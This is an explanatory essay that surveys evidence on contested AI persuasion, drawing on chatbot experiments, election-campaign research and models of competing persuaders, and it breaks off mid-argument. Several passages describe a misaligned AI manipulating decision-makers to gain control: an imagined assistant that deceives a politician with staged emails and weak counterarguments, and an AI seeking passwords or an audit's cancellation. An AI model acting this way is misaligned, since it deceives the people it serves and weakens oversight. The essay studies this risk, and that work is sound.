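# Counter-persuasion and contested influence in assessments of AI manipulation risk

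## What it means for AI persuasion to be contested

AI persuasion means using artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. In most current research, the persuader is a chatbot built on a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text. The chatbot holds a written conversation with one person and argues for a position its operator chose. Much of this is ordinary argument. Researchers call it manipulation to influence someone without their full awareness or understanding, but they disagree about where honest persuasion stops, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science that experts from more than 30 countries advised on.

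Persuasion is contested when its audience also hears from capable opponents of the persuader. Elections, trials and most public arguments about policy are contested in this way. Most experiments that measure AI persuasion have one AI talk with one person, with no opponent present.

Some researchers fear that a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could use persuasion to bring about a takeover. In a takeover, AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse. How seriously to take this fear depends partly on who would argue against the system and how successful they would be.

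Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that AI agents much more intelligent than humans, if they had problematic objectives, would plausibly have instrumental reasons to seek power over people, because almost any aim is easier to reach with more money, more computing hardware and nobody able to switch the system off. But people control these resources at the start. They own the data centres, hold the passwords and decide which software may move money or run code. A misaligned AI could try to break in, and to the extent that it succeeded, persuasion would matter less. Persuading someone may be easier, though, and an official who believes the AI will grant it access legitimately and defend the decision afterwards. Bengio and colleagues list persuasion among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, alongside deception, evasion of oversight and self-replication,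 and they expect that a system would have to combine several of them.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a very large version of the standard design, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and was then randomly assigned to a treatment or control group. The treatment group talked to a model instructed to argue for a fixed stance, for between two and ten turns (the average was seven turns and nine minutes). The control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again, and the researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference between the two groups' average ratings.

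The control group accounts for changes in people's answers that happen without any persuasion. People may reconsider, or may have misread the question the first time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treatment group moves from 50 to 61 and the control group from 50 to 52. Two points of the treatment group's change would have happened anyway, so the effect is nine points. Random assignment justifies this subtraction because it makes the groups alike on average, so anything else that changes opinion should affect both.

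Studies give their control groups different tasks. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), the control group watched a video on an unrelated subject. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so the result excludes the effect of merely talking to a chatbot.

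The effects are large by the standards of political communication. In the 2025 experiments the average condition moved people 9.4 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 15.9 points for a model with every persuasive setting turned up. In the 2026 experiments AI moved opinion by about 14 points, more than any group of human experts did. The effects also fade. A month after talking to one of the 2025 models, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their 2026 participants after five to ten months, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

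All of these figures are gross effects, meaning they measure how much a persuader changes opinion, relative to a control group, when nobody argues back. The design did not include a second AI to argue the other side or a reporter to check the first one's claims. The follow-up surveys are a little closer to ordinary life because participants had months to encounter other information. But the decline over those months combines the effects of that exposure with forgetting, and nobody tried to rebut what the AI had told each participant.

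Ben Tappin, who worked on both sets of experiments, has argued in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that an effect of this kind always depends on what people would have seen otherwise. Recent chatbots have a consistently large effect compared with no persuasion at all and a smaller one compared with a static text such as an email. The evidence is mixed when the comparison is a video advertisement. Tappin asks what the chatbot replaces, but contested persuasion raises a further question, because the same person may also hear an opponent's message.

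### From gross to net

The net effect is the change that remains after all rival persuaders have had their effect. To see how much it can differ from the gross effect, suppose an attacker tries to manipulate an audience of 1,000 people while a defender tries to keep their judgement accurate. Everyone starts at 50, and each side alone would move a listener ten points, but in opposite directions. Only reach varies, which is the share of the intended audience that receives a message and attends to it.

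| Who gets through | Average opinion afterwards | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker reaches all 1,000, nobody answers | 60 | +10 |
| Attacker and defender both reach all 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Attacker reaches all 1,000, defender reaches 400 | 56 | +6 |

The net effect is *g*ₐ*r*ₐ − *g*ᵈ*r*ᵈ, where *g* is each side's gross effect and *r* is its reach. For the last row, this gives 10 × 1 − 10 × 0.4 = 6.

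The attacker's gross effect is ten points in every row, so a laboratory that tested the attacker alone would report the same number for all three situations. The average in the last row combines four hundred people who are back where they began with six hundred who have moved the full ten points. If the outcome depends on those six hundred, the defender has made no difference to it.

This arithmetic rests on two assumptions. The first is that the effects simply add, so that an answer removes exactly as much influence as the claim added, which has to be tested empirically. The second is that the reach of each side is known. Chen and colleagues borrow a distinction from political science between *receiving* a message and *accepting* it, and they point out that research on AI persuasion has concentrated almost entirely on acceptance. Experimenters who pay people to sit through a conversation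 ensure that the message is received, so their results don't show how many people it would reach outside the experiment.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Conversations in favour of a candidate raised support for that candidate by around two to three points out of 100. Each chatbot argued unopposed, so the experiment leaves open whether these similar gross effects would cancel out if a voter heard both. Vargiu and Nai caution that real political settings are full of contrasting messages competing for attention, and Bengio and colleagues say only that competing viewpoints *could* limit the impact of any one source.

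### Who would answer

Counter-persuasion is any attempt to prevent or undo the effect of someone else's persuasion, by rebutting the message or discrediting its source. Four kinds of opponent might try this against a misaligned AI, and they have quite different powers.

The most familiar source of counter-persuasion is rival campaigns by parties, lobby groups, companies or states that want the opposite result. They have the money and motive to argue the opposite case to the same audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that rival campaigners on issues such as immigration and public health often compete for the same people. However, rivals want to win, whether or not the audience ends up with accurate beliefs. A rival campaign could cancel an attacker's effect with falsehoods of its own, and it has little reason to speak up about manipulation that does not harm its own side.

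Aligned AI systems, those that act as their developers and users intend, could match an attacker's speed and volume. They can also talk people out of beliefs. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues review, three rounds of conversation with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points among 2,190 participants, and the effect persisted two months later. AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so both sides can use this ability. An aligned system could also check another AI's work before it reaches a human reader, which no campaign can do.

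Counter-persuasion can target the source of a message. Journalists can find out who is behind a message and tell the public, and outside researchers can similarly test AI models and publicise their lies. There is some evidence that this can work. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to argue people out of misconceptions about economics, and was less persuasive when it appeared politically biased. But attackers can also use this tactic to discredit honest sources. The model in this experiment was instructed to defend the consensus of academic economists and avoid deception, so the loss of trust made people harder to correct.

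Institutions such as courts, regulators and security agencies can do more than argue. A court can order a company to produce its records and make witnesses answer questions under oath. A security agency can look for covert operations and publish what it knows, as the United States did when it declassified intelligence to undermine Russia's war on Ukraine. Regulators can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover under the European Union's AI Act, which bans manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that lead people into significantly harmful decisions they would not otherwise have taken. As Tappin observes, neither the Act nor its guidelines seem to specify what "otherwise" means, and as of mid-2026 there had been no major enforcement cases. Unlike a rebuttal, a ban or a fine would leave existing beliefs alone and reduce the attacker's reach. In the example above,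 that means lowering *r*ₐ instead of raising *r*ᵈ.

### The public and the people who decide

How useful these opponents are depends on whom the attacker is trying to persuade. An attacker who wants to sway mass opinion, whether among voters, consumers or the public at large, has to reach millions of people, and it is hard to do that without rivals and reporters noticing. Public opinion is also slow to change. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will still consume relatively little political news even with widespread AI use, and that lasting change in opinion at scale will remain difficult.

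The other target is a handful of people with power over a decision, such as a minister, a chief executive, or the staff who audit an AI system and can withdraw it. The attacker may need to change only one belief held by one person. The forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* illustrates this with a busy politician whose AI assistant is trying to sideline a longtime adviser. Over a month, the politician hears from the chief of staff that the adviser has been oddly absent, reads a think-tank report critical of the adviser's record, and receives a flood of emails from constituents about an issue the adviser said to ignore. All of this traces back in some way to the same AI. The assistant's earlier advice has been excellent, but when the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, it supplies the weakest counterarguments it can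 find.

This case is imagined and deliberately pessimistic, since the AI is trying hard to deceive and nobody has taken precautions, but it shows a real difference between the politician and the public as targets. When the AI makes its claims in a private conversation, the adviser it accuses cannot rebut them and a newspaper cannot check them. The opponents best placed to help would be close to the decision, perhaps a second AI system in the same office or a security service with access to the logs. The two targets also overlap, since the constituents' emails in the story, whether real or forged, are a way to influence the politician through what looks like public opinion.

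Most of the experimental evidence concerns the first target. The participants were survey volunteers who typically discussed a policy with a stranger and had no decision to make that would affect others. Bengio and colleagues cite one smaller study that is closer to the second target. In half-hour tasks with realistic scenarios, documents of 40,000 words and money at stake, an AI that set out to cause mistakes raised the error rate of 108 participants by 40 percentage points. This is a striking increase, but it comes from a small sample and is also a gross effect.

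Writers disagree about how opposition would change numbers like these. Some think rival persuaders with similar tools would largely cancel each other out, so the net effect would stay small however large the gross effects became. Others think accurate defenders would win, because the truth gives them an advantage that an attacker cannot easily copy. More pessimistic writers think opposition would often go unheard, because people would rely on the misleading AI to tell them what the other side says. Still others hold that the contest itself does harm, whoever wins, by teaching people to distrust honest sources along with dishonest ones.

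## The view that rival persuaders largely cancel each other out

The most optimistic view of contested AI persuasion starts from election campaigns, which researchers understand better than any other contest between persuaders. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), an essay sceptical of the claim that AI will upend elections, puts spending on the 2024 US election cycle at more than $15 billion. Both main parties had professional staff, detailed voter data and strong reasons to win. Yet political scientists who measure how far campaign messages change votes usually find an effect close to zero. On the optimistic view, this is because each side answers the other, and AI persuaders would do the same.

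The argument requires that competing campaigns have a small net effect, and that the effect is small *because* they cancel each other out. There is good evidence for small effects, at least in American general elections. The evidence about the cause fits the argument less well, and whether the finding carries over to AI depends on the cause.

### Opposing messages in experiments

The most direct support for cancellation comes from experiments on framing. A frame presents an issue so that one consideration stands out. For example, a rally by an extremist group can be framed as a matter of free speech or of public safety. A single frame often shifts opinion. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how opposing frames affect opinion by giving adults and students different combinations of frames about such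 a rally or about limits on urban growth. Competition altered the frames' influence but did not eliminate it. The quality of a frame also mattered more than how often people encountered it, so repeating a weak frame is a poor way to counter a strong one.

Their later paper, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), varied the timing of opposing messages. Messages received together cancelled each other out, as the optimistic view predicts. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought the information through carefully instead stayed closer to what they had heard first.

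Timing can therefore give one of two equally good persuaders an advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two opposing messages each shift a listener's opinion by ten points, but the effect of the first has faded to four points by the time the second arrives. The listener ends up six points closer to the second side. An election campaign, in which both sides talk constantly until a fixed date, is fairly close to the condition in which messages cancelled, but a single claim made to an official the evening before a decision is not.

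### When a campaign contacts a voter

Framing experiments take place in surveys. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) examines real campaigns, pooling 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies. Like the chatbot experiments, field experiments compare randomly assigned groups, but the persuader is a real campaign and the outcome is usually how people vote.

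Working America, a canvassing organisation, carried out the nine new studies in 2015 and 2016. In the randomised ones, it first recruited voters to online surveys with dozens of questions, so that they would not connect the survey with the person who later knocked on their door. Canvassers opened every conversation in the same way and, once they had identified the voter, followed either a persuasive or a placebo script. The persuasive script asked which issue mattered most to the voter's family and then compared the candidates on that issue. A follow-up survey went to everyone in both groups who had answered the door. This design removes a common doubt in campaign research about whether voters noticed the message at all.

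Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on votes in general elections was zero. The pooled estimate for personal contact in the last two months before an election was 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). For mail, television, online advertisements and leaflets, it was 0.28 points (−0.27 to 0.83). Before adding their own studies, they judged that campaign contact changes the vote of about one person in 800, or one in 175 on the most generous reading of the literature.

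The exceptions are more relevant to AI than the average is. Campaigns could persuade people months before a general election, and in four cases the researchers could follow what happened next. The figures are percentage points of support gained.

| Campaign | Early message, measured at once | Early message, measured again later | Similar message close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailers in state legislative races | +3.0 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
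| Television advertising for Rick Perry, candidate for governor of Texas | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Canvassing for a US Senate seat in Ohio | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing in a special election for a state legislature | +5.8 | +1.9 | not measured |

Only the effects in the first column are clearly different from zero. The late estimates are imprecise, and the one for mailers is compatible with an effect as large as the early one. In Ohio, though, the gap between early and late canvassing was too large to attribute to chance. The Perry advertisements lost their effect within a week.

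Persuasion also worked in primaries, where the candidates share a party, and in ballot measures, where people vote directly on a policy. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, Working America's canvass raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, and a less precise estimate from the final week was still nine points.

The remaining exceptions involved unusually careful targeting. In Oregon in 2008, a pro-choice group used a survey to find voters who shared its position on abortion, many of whom did not realise that their Republican senator was not consistently pro-choice. It sent mailers only to those voters and changed the vote by an estimated 3.9 points. In a shorter piece for practitioners, *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman report that Working America used early experiments to find responsive voters. In one state,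 this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition. Few campaigns can afford to work this way, which is one reason the average stays so low. An AI system that could test thousands of messages cheaply would be less limited by cost.

### Cancellation, weakness or saturation

A near-zero average effect has at least three possible explanations, which predict different things. Both sides' messages may work and offset each other, the messages may be weak, or the audience may have heard so much already that one more message adds nothing.

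| Why campaign messages seem to do little | One extra message to one voter | One side stops campaigning altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Moves the voter | Opinion shifts towards the other side |
| Weak messages | Little change | Little change |
| Saturation | Little change | Opinion may shift a great deal |

Kalla and Broockman's studies are the best-known evidence of a stalemate between rival campaigns, but they count against the usual explanation, that effective campaigns offset each other. The studies compare individual voters who received an extra campaign visit with those who did not. The opposing campaign does not know who received the visit, so it cannot respond to that group alone, and both groups hear the same things from the other side. If campaigns were effective and merely offset each other, the extra visit would still move the people who received it. Near a general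 election, it did not. Kalla and Broockman themselves conclude that effects are minimal "not because campaign effects cancel each other out".

Competition still matters in their account, because someone who has heard both sides for weeks and knows each candidate's party has little left to learn from a canvasser. They cite earlier work by Druckman in which hearing both sides of a debate limited the effect of a frame and often eliminated it. Opposition of this kind makes each message less effective to begin with, rather than subtracting a second effect from the first, so in the formula for net effect it lowers *g*, the gross effect, for both sides.

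Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that competition alone does not make rival persuaders cancel each other out. Nearly all the primaries and ballot measures they examined were competitive, yet campaigns persuaded people there. Those elections lacked a party label. Much of what a misaligned AI might want someone to believe, such as that an audit is unnecessary or that a colleague is unreliable, has no party label either, so in that respect it looks more like a ballot measure than a presidential race.

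The canvassers were capable persuaders, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain why they could not move voters in a general election. Their effect in Philadelphia was 11 points, nearly three times the average in other primary experiments. In North Carolina, the same organisation raised turnout by nearly two points, 43% more than earlier research would predict. The Ohio canvass worked in August but had stopped working by the autumn.

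Saturation is harder to rule out. Voters may already have heard all the arguments, even if they weren't tired of canvassers. Kalla and Broockman rule out only canvassing fatigue, because the vast majority of voters in these races had received no other persuasive visit at home. Their own theory is that by election day people have already absorbed whatever information they care to keep, which is also a kind of saturation. Their experiments cannot show what would happen if one side's arguments vanished from the news for a year. They acknowledge that they mostly measured single contacts rather than whole campaigns, and they suggest randomly assigning entire campaign strategies to districts.

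Simon and Altay review two larger experiments that come closer to that. In one, a political campaign showed about 1.7 million voters it considered persuadable an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months. The advertisements produced only small changes in turnout. Because only one side supplied the extra advertisements, cancellation cannot easily explain the result. In the other, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. This result is harder to interpret because the feeds lost both sides' advertisements at once, so the advertisements may have been weak, or strong but cancelling each other out.

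Reactions to a single message can also cancel out, so that a message which attracts half its audience and repels the other half appears to have no effect on average. Kalla and Broockman found an example in North Carolina, where leaflets against the Republican governor seemed to win over Black voters and put off white ones. To find out whether this happens often, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people, in 59 experiments run week by week during the campaign. The average advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small across senders, viewers and kinds of content, so the average is unlikely to conceal large opposite reactions.

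In another field experiment, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) bought digital advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times and looked for changes in the actual vote in the precincts that received them. This effect was also small.

Together, these studies suggest that persuasion has small effects because messages are weak and audiences are well informed, rather than because rival messages cancel out. If human messages are merely weak, people are protected from AI manipulation only until somebody builds a stronger persuader. If voters are hard to persuade because they have already heard the arguments, they are much safer on old questions than on new ones. For example, a politician who has followed the immigration debate for twenty years may be nearly impossible to persuade on immigration but still believe a new accusation about a member of staff.

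### When one side outspends the other

To test for cancellation directly, studies compare places where the two sides advertised unequally. American television makes this possible because each market covers a fixed group of counties, so neighbouring counties with similar voters can be in different markets, and one can see many more advertisements for a candidate than the other. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) used such borders to study the presidential campaigns from 2004 to 2012. Advertising had almost no effect on total turnout, but it did affect candidates' vote shares. When a party's lead in advertising grew by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between places, its lead in the vote grew by about half a percentage point.

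Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, extended this to elections between 2000 and 2018 for offices from president down to state treasurer. They explain in Newsday that they compared neighbouring counties across market borders. They also allowed for lasting differences between counties and for trends within states. Otherwise they might have mistaken a candidate's habit of advertising in friendly places for an effect of the advertisements. According to HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?*, they estimated that airing 1,000 more advertisements than the opponent gained a candidate about 0.2 percentage points of the vote. Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2016 and Joe Biden won it in 2020, each by about 0.7 points, so a lead of a few thousand advertisements could matter in a state that close.

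The effect was much larger in elections for lower offices, where voters know less about the candidates. This fits Kalla and Broockman's view that people are easier to persuade when they have heard less. It also means that one side can gain most from an imbalance in elections that attract relatively little attention.

The two teams disagree about how advertising works. Spenkuch and Toniatti think it mainly changes which party's supporters turn out, leaving total turnout about the same. Vavreck and Sides told The New Republic, in *Do Political Ads Even Work?*, that it mostly changes what people think of the candidates. On either account, the side with more advertisements gains, but the first would matter less for AI takeover, because an attacker who wants an official to believe something false gains nothing from mobilising people who already agree.

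This is easier to reconcile with the near-zero average from field experiments than it first appears. An effect of a few tenths of a point lies well within Kalla and Broockman's interval for mail and advertising, and television was one of the media on which they had least evidence. Coppock made a similar point about his own results in Yale's announcement, *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), saying that the effects were small but could still decide a close election.

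The presidential election of 2000 is the standard example. Gordon and Hartmann (2013) estimated how each state would have voted if neither side had advertised, and found that three states would have gone to the other candidate. The two campaigns' advertising nearly cancelled out, but the remaining effect was enough to change the winner in those states. In Florida, George W. Bush's campaign ran twice as many advertisements as Al Gore's. Spenkuch estimates, in Pavlus's *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time*, that closing this gap would have cost Bush about 2% of the popular vote relative to Gore. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Such counterfactuals depend on the statistical model behind them, and almost anything could have changed the result in Florida. But they show that when rival campaigns largely cancel each other out, the remaining difference can still decide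 a close election.

Cancellation is therefore reassuring only where the two sides are roughly equal, and any inequality matters more as persuaders get stronger. Suppose both sides have the same gross effect, *g*, but the attacker reaches 80% of the audience and the defender 60%. The net effect is then *g* × (0.8 − 0.6), or a fifth of *g*. If *g* is one point, which is generous for a campaign advertisement, the attacker gains 0.2 points. If *g* is ten points, close to the average for conversations with AI in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the attacker gains two points, ten times as much, even though both sides have improved equally.

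Giving rival campaigns the same tools may not make them equally persuasive, either. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) studied the experiments that campaigns run to choose between advertisements. It is hard to predict which advertisement will persuade, so testing helps, but it mainly benefits campaigns that can afford to show the winning advertisement widely. A technique available to everyone can therefore widen the gap between campaigns. Two campaigns with the same budget can also get very different amounts of exposure, because voters hear about candidates through the news as well as through paid messages. Barari and a co-author found that a lead over an opponent in television news mentions was associated with a county vote share two to three points higher, compared with one to three points for an equivalent lead in advertisements. This is a correlation, and popular candidates may simply get more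 coverage.

### Would chatbots persuade people to a draw?

Coppock raised the cancellation view for AI in a December 2025 *MIT Technology Review* article, asking whether chatbots would persuade us "to a draw". Research in his field shows why the question is still open. A draw requires that both sides use chatbots of similar quality and that the same people talk to both. An advertisement can reach someone who is waiting for a football match to resume, but a conversation needs a willing participant, and people may choose the chatbot that already agrees with them.

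Simon and Altay reach a similarly calm conclusion for different reasons. They "do not fully subscribe" to the argument that AI's good effects on elections will counterbalance its bad ones, because the good effects are still speculative. They expect both kinds of effect to be small. They think people are hard to persuade in large numbers, pay little attention to politics, and rely on a few sources they already trust when they do pay attention. A flood of false material from unknown accounts would therefore mostly go unread, whether or not anyone answered it.

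In their argument, rivals serve mainly as a deterrent. A news outlet that used AI to mislead its audience would risk being exposed by a competitor and losing its reputation, so most outlets have good reason not to try. This deters organisations that have an audience to lose, but it is less effective against an anonymous persuader or an AI system whose users do not suspect it.

Their evidence comes largely from the elections of 2023 and 2024. Fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages that researchers examined in India contained AI-generated content. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election. Meta reported that AI produced less than 1% of the election misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms. These figures show that few people used AI to deceive voters in those campaigns and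 that the predicted disaster did not happen, but not how persuasive a serious attempt would have been. Simon and Altay accept part of this, since they think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but leaves room for subtler ones.

They also doubt that AI companions will have unusual power over the people who grow attached to them. Partners tend to share political views because they chose each other that way, and researchers have found little sign that they argue each other into agreement. If a spouse cannot change someone's politics, they see little reason to think a chatbot could. The comparison works well for party loyalty but less well for ordinary factual claims. Someone who would never change party for a spouse will still usually believe that spouse about who telephoned that afternoon, and a manipulative assistant could do a lot of damage with false claims of that kind.

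The chatbot experiments published in December 2025 weakened one part of the sceptical case, the claim that persuasion has only weak effects. Altay said the chatbots' effects were "much bigger" than those of classic campaigns and closer to what an expert achieves in person, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*. The magazine reports that professionally made video advertisements typically move opinion on policy by about 4.5 points, and that the chatbots moved it considerably further. Conversations with current models are therefore not weakly persuasive, at least among people paid to take part. Sceptics now rely more on the difficulty of getting people into those conversations. *Don't Panic (Yet)* had already made that point in July 2025, citing evidence that it cost more to expose people to a persuasive chatbot than to ordinary campaign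 messages.

Kalla and Broockman's research gives another reason not to apply the new numbers directly to elections. Campaign messages work best outside active campaigns and when opinion is measured immediately, and most survey experiments share those conditions. Chatbots moved people by two to three points on presidential candidates in 2024, when party labels were present and voters had already heard a great deal, but much further on policies. A chatbot may meet the same resistance as a canvasser. That resistance would come from what voters already know and whom they already support, so it would not depend on a rival chatbot.

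### Whether campaigns are a fair comparison

One objection to drawing lessons about AI from elections is that elections are unusually even contests. In a two-party system, each side can usually raise enough money to compete, and donors give more to close races. Everyone knows who the opponent is and when the vote will take place. Some countries also enforce a balance. Since 2009, Mexico's electoral authority has allocated all radio and television advertisements in federal campaigns, under a reform meant to reduce inequalities in access. No one has set up such conditions for a contest with a misaligned AI. The AI could choose the moment and the audience, and the defenders might not know that a contest had begun.

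Defenders of the comparison can reply that most of the balance in American politics comes from campaigns' strong incentive to catch up when they fall behind, rather than from regulation. Companies and governments that stand to lose from an AI's manipulation would have the same incentive to counter it. Uneven contests are also common in elections for lower offices, and the leads that Barari studied were associated with differences of only a few points. Voters still have their own loyalties and experience to draw on when one side stops making its case.

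The reply is reasonably strong where the target is public opinion on a familiar political issue. To change opinion substantially and lastingly, an attacker would have to stay ahead of motivated opponents for months, while audiences forgot most of what it told them. Even so, two opposing campaigns that used the same chatbot might get different results. Vargiu and Nai point out that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know", and can spread more inaccuracies on one side of an argument than on the other even when the models are instructed to be truthful.

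The argument that rival persuaders cancel each other out is much weaker when the target is a small group of decision-makers. An opponent has to notice that it is losing before it can catch up. Campaigns can count each other's advertisements, but nobody outside the room can see what an AI assistant suggests to a minister. The exceptions in Kalla and Broockman's research also look like the circumstances a patient attacker would choose. Campaigns did persuade people when they reached them before the opposing arguments, when the question had no party label, or when experiments had identified who would respond. In a general election, these advantages fade before the vote because the date is fixed and the other side has months to make its case. An AI seeking a password or the cancellation of an audit could make its request before the advantages faded.

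## The view that accurate defenders would win the contest

Evidence from election campaigns suggests that a defender can at best cancel out an opponent's influence. A more optimistic view is that the accurate side has an advantage, so competition moves people towards the truth instead of back to where they started. If so, a misaligned AI would gain little from a false claim once a capable opponent answered it. Support for this view comes mostly from economics and computer science, where researchers can prove that competition favours the truth under particular assumptions.

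### Evidence that people can hide but not forge

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The parties in their model hold verifiable evidence, which they can withhold but not fake.

Suppose an AI system has failed six of ten safety tests. An official will require one extra week of testing for each failure, so the right answer is six weeks. The developer has all ten results and wants as little extra testing as possible.

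If the official hears only from the developer, the developer shows the four passes. A trusting official assumes the other tests went the same way and requires no extra testing. A sceptical official who knows there were ten tests, and knows what the developer wants, reasons that the developer would have shown any other passes. This official counts the six missing results as failures and requires six weeks of extra testing. Competition is unnecessary here, but only because the official knows how many results to expect.

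The next case adds a watchdog that holds the same results and wants as much extra testing as possible. The official is again the trusting one, and judges by the share of failures among the results presented.

1. By showing all six failures, the watchdog can guarantee at least six weeks. If the developer shows its four passes, the share is six in ten, and if it shows fewer, the share is higher.
2. By showing all four passes, the developer can guarantee at most six weeks, for the same reason.
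3. Neither side can push the official past the other's guarantee, so the official requires exactly six weeks.

The official reaches the right answer without knowing how many tests there were or what either party wanted. Milgrom and Roberts' main argument for competition is that the decision-maker needs less knowledge and less strategic sophistication when interests are sufficiently opposed. The argument depends on that opposition. If the second party were another developer that also wanted little testing, both would hide the failures and the trusting official would again require no testing.

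The example also assumes that showing evidence costs nothing. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) studied what happens when it does cost something, for example because a firm must pay lawyers or reveal a trade secret. In their model, each party may have a different piece of evidence, or none. Each party expects that if it stays silent, the other's evidence will still pull the decision-maker towards the truth, so it has less reason to pay for disclosure. This can leave the decision-maker worse off with two parties than with one, even if the two want opposite things.

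Penalties for concealment have the reverse effect, because each party then discloses more when it expects others to do so. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which the US road-safety regulator fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Regulators and courts may therefore help accurate defenders even without making arguments themselves.

### When another persuader adds information

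Persuaders can also choose which facts to look for. In a standard example by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, a judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be. The prosecutor wants convictions and can design the investigation, but must report its result honestly. The best design for the prosecutor flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, even though the prosecutor reports honestly.

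A defence lawyer who can order further investigations would undo this. The defence gains by separating out some of the innocent whenever the judge convicts people whose guilt remains in doubt, and the prosecutor gains by separating out some of the guilty whenever the judge acquits people who might be guilty. The outcome is stable only when the judge knows which 30 people are guilty and convicts them.

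Competition between persuaders can increase or reduce the information revealed, as Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show in *Competition in Persuasion*. They identify the condition under which competing persuaders never reveal less than they would by colluding, whatever their preferences. Roughly, each must be able to add any further information that could be produced, no matter what the others have done. The two lawyers meet this condition if both can order any test. An AI system and its critics would not meet it if only the AI could read the relevant records.

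People also reveal somewhat less than the theory predicts. In the laboratory study *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021), two senders revealed more information than one sender did, but not all of it.

### Several flawed advisers

A defender in these models does not have to be honest or well-meaning, since the prosecutor and the defence lawyer each want only to win. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI. They ask whether someone who consults several misaligned AI advisers can do as well as someone with a single aligned one.

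Their condition is that the user's goals are approximately a weighted average of the advisers' goals. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be how good action *a* is for the user when the true state of the world is *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be how good it is for adviser *i*. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state

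|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

The error ε measures how far the best weighted average is from what the user wants. Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system cares about the patient but also favours its sponsor's drug. With invented numbers, two such systems might look like this:

| | Value of prescribing drug A | Value of prescribing drug B |
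|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| AI sponsored by the maker of A | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| AI sponsored by the maker of B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two AIs | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The first AI would steer the doctor towards the worse drug. But the biases offset each other exactly, so the average matches the doctor's own values and ε is zero.

Collina and colleagues prove that the user's expected result in any equilibrium is then at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser. In an equilibrium, no adviser can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. If the doctor were doing worse than the bound allows, any adviser could switch to being fully helpful, and the doctor would then do as well as with an aligned one. Since the doctor's values are an average of the advisers' values, a change that helps the doctor must also help at least one adviser. That adviser would gain by switching, so the situation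 could not have been an equilibrium.

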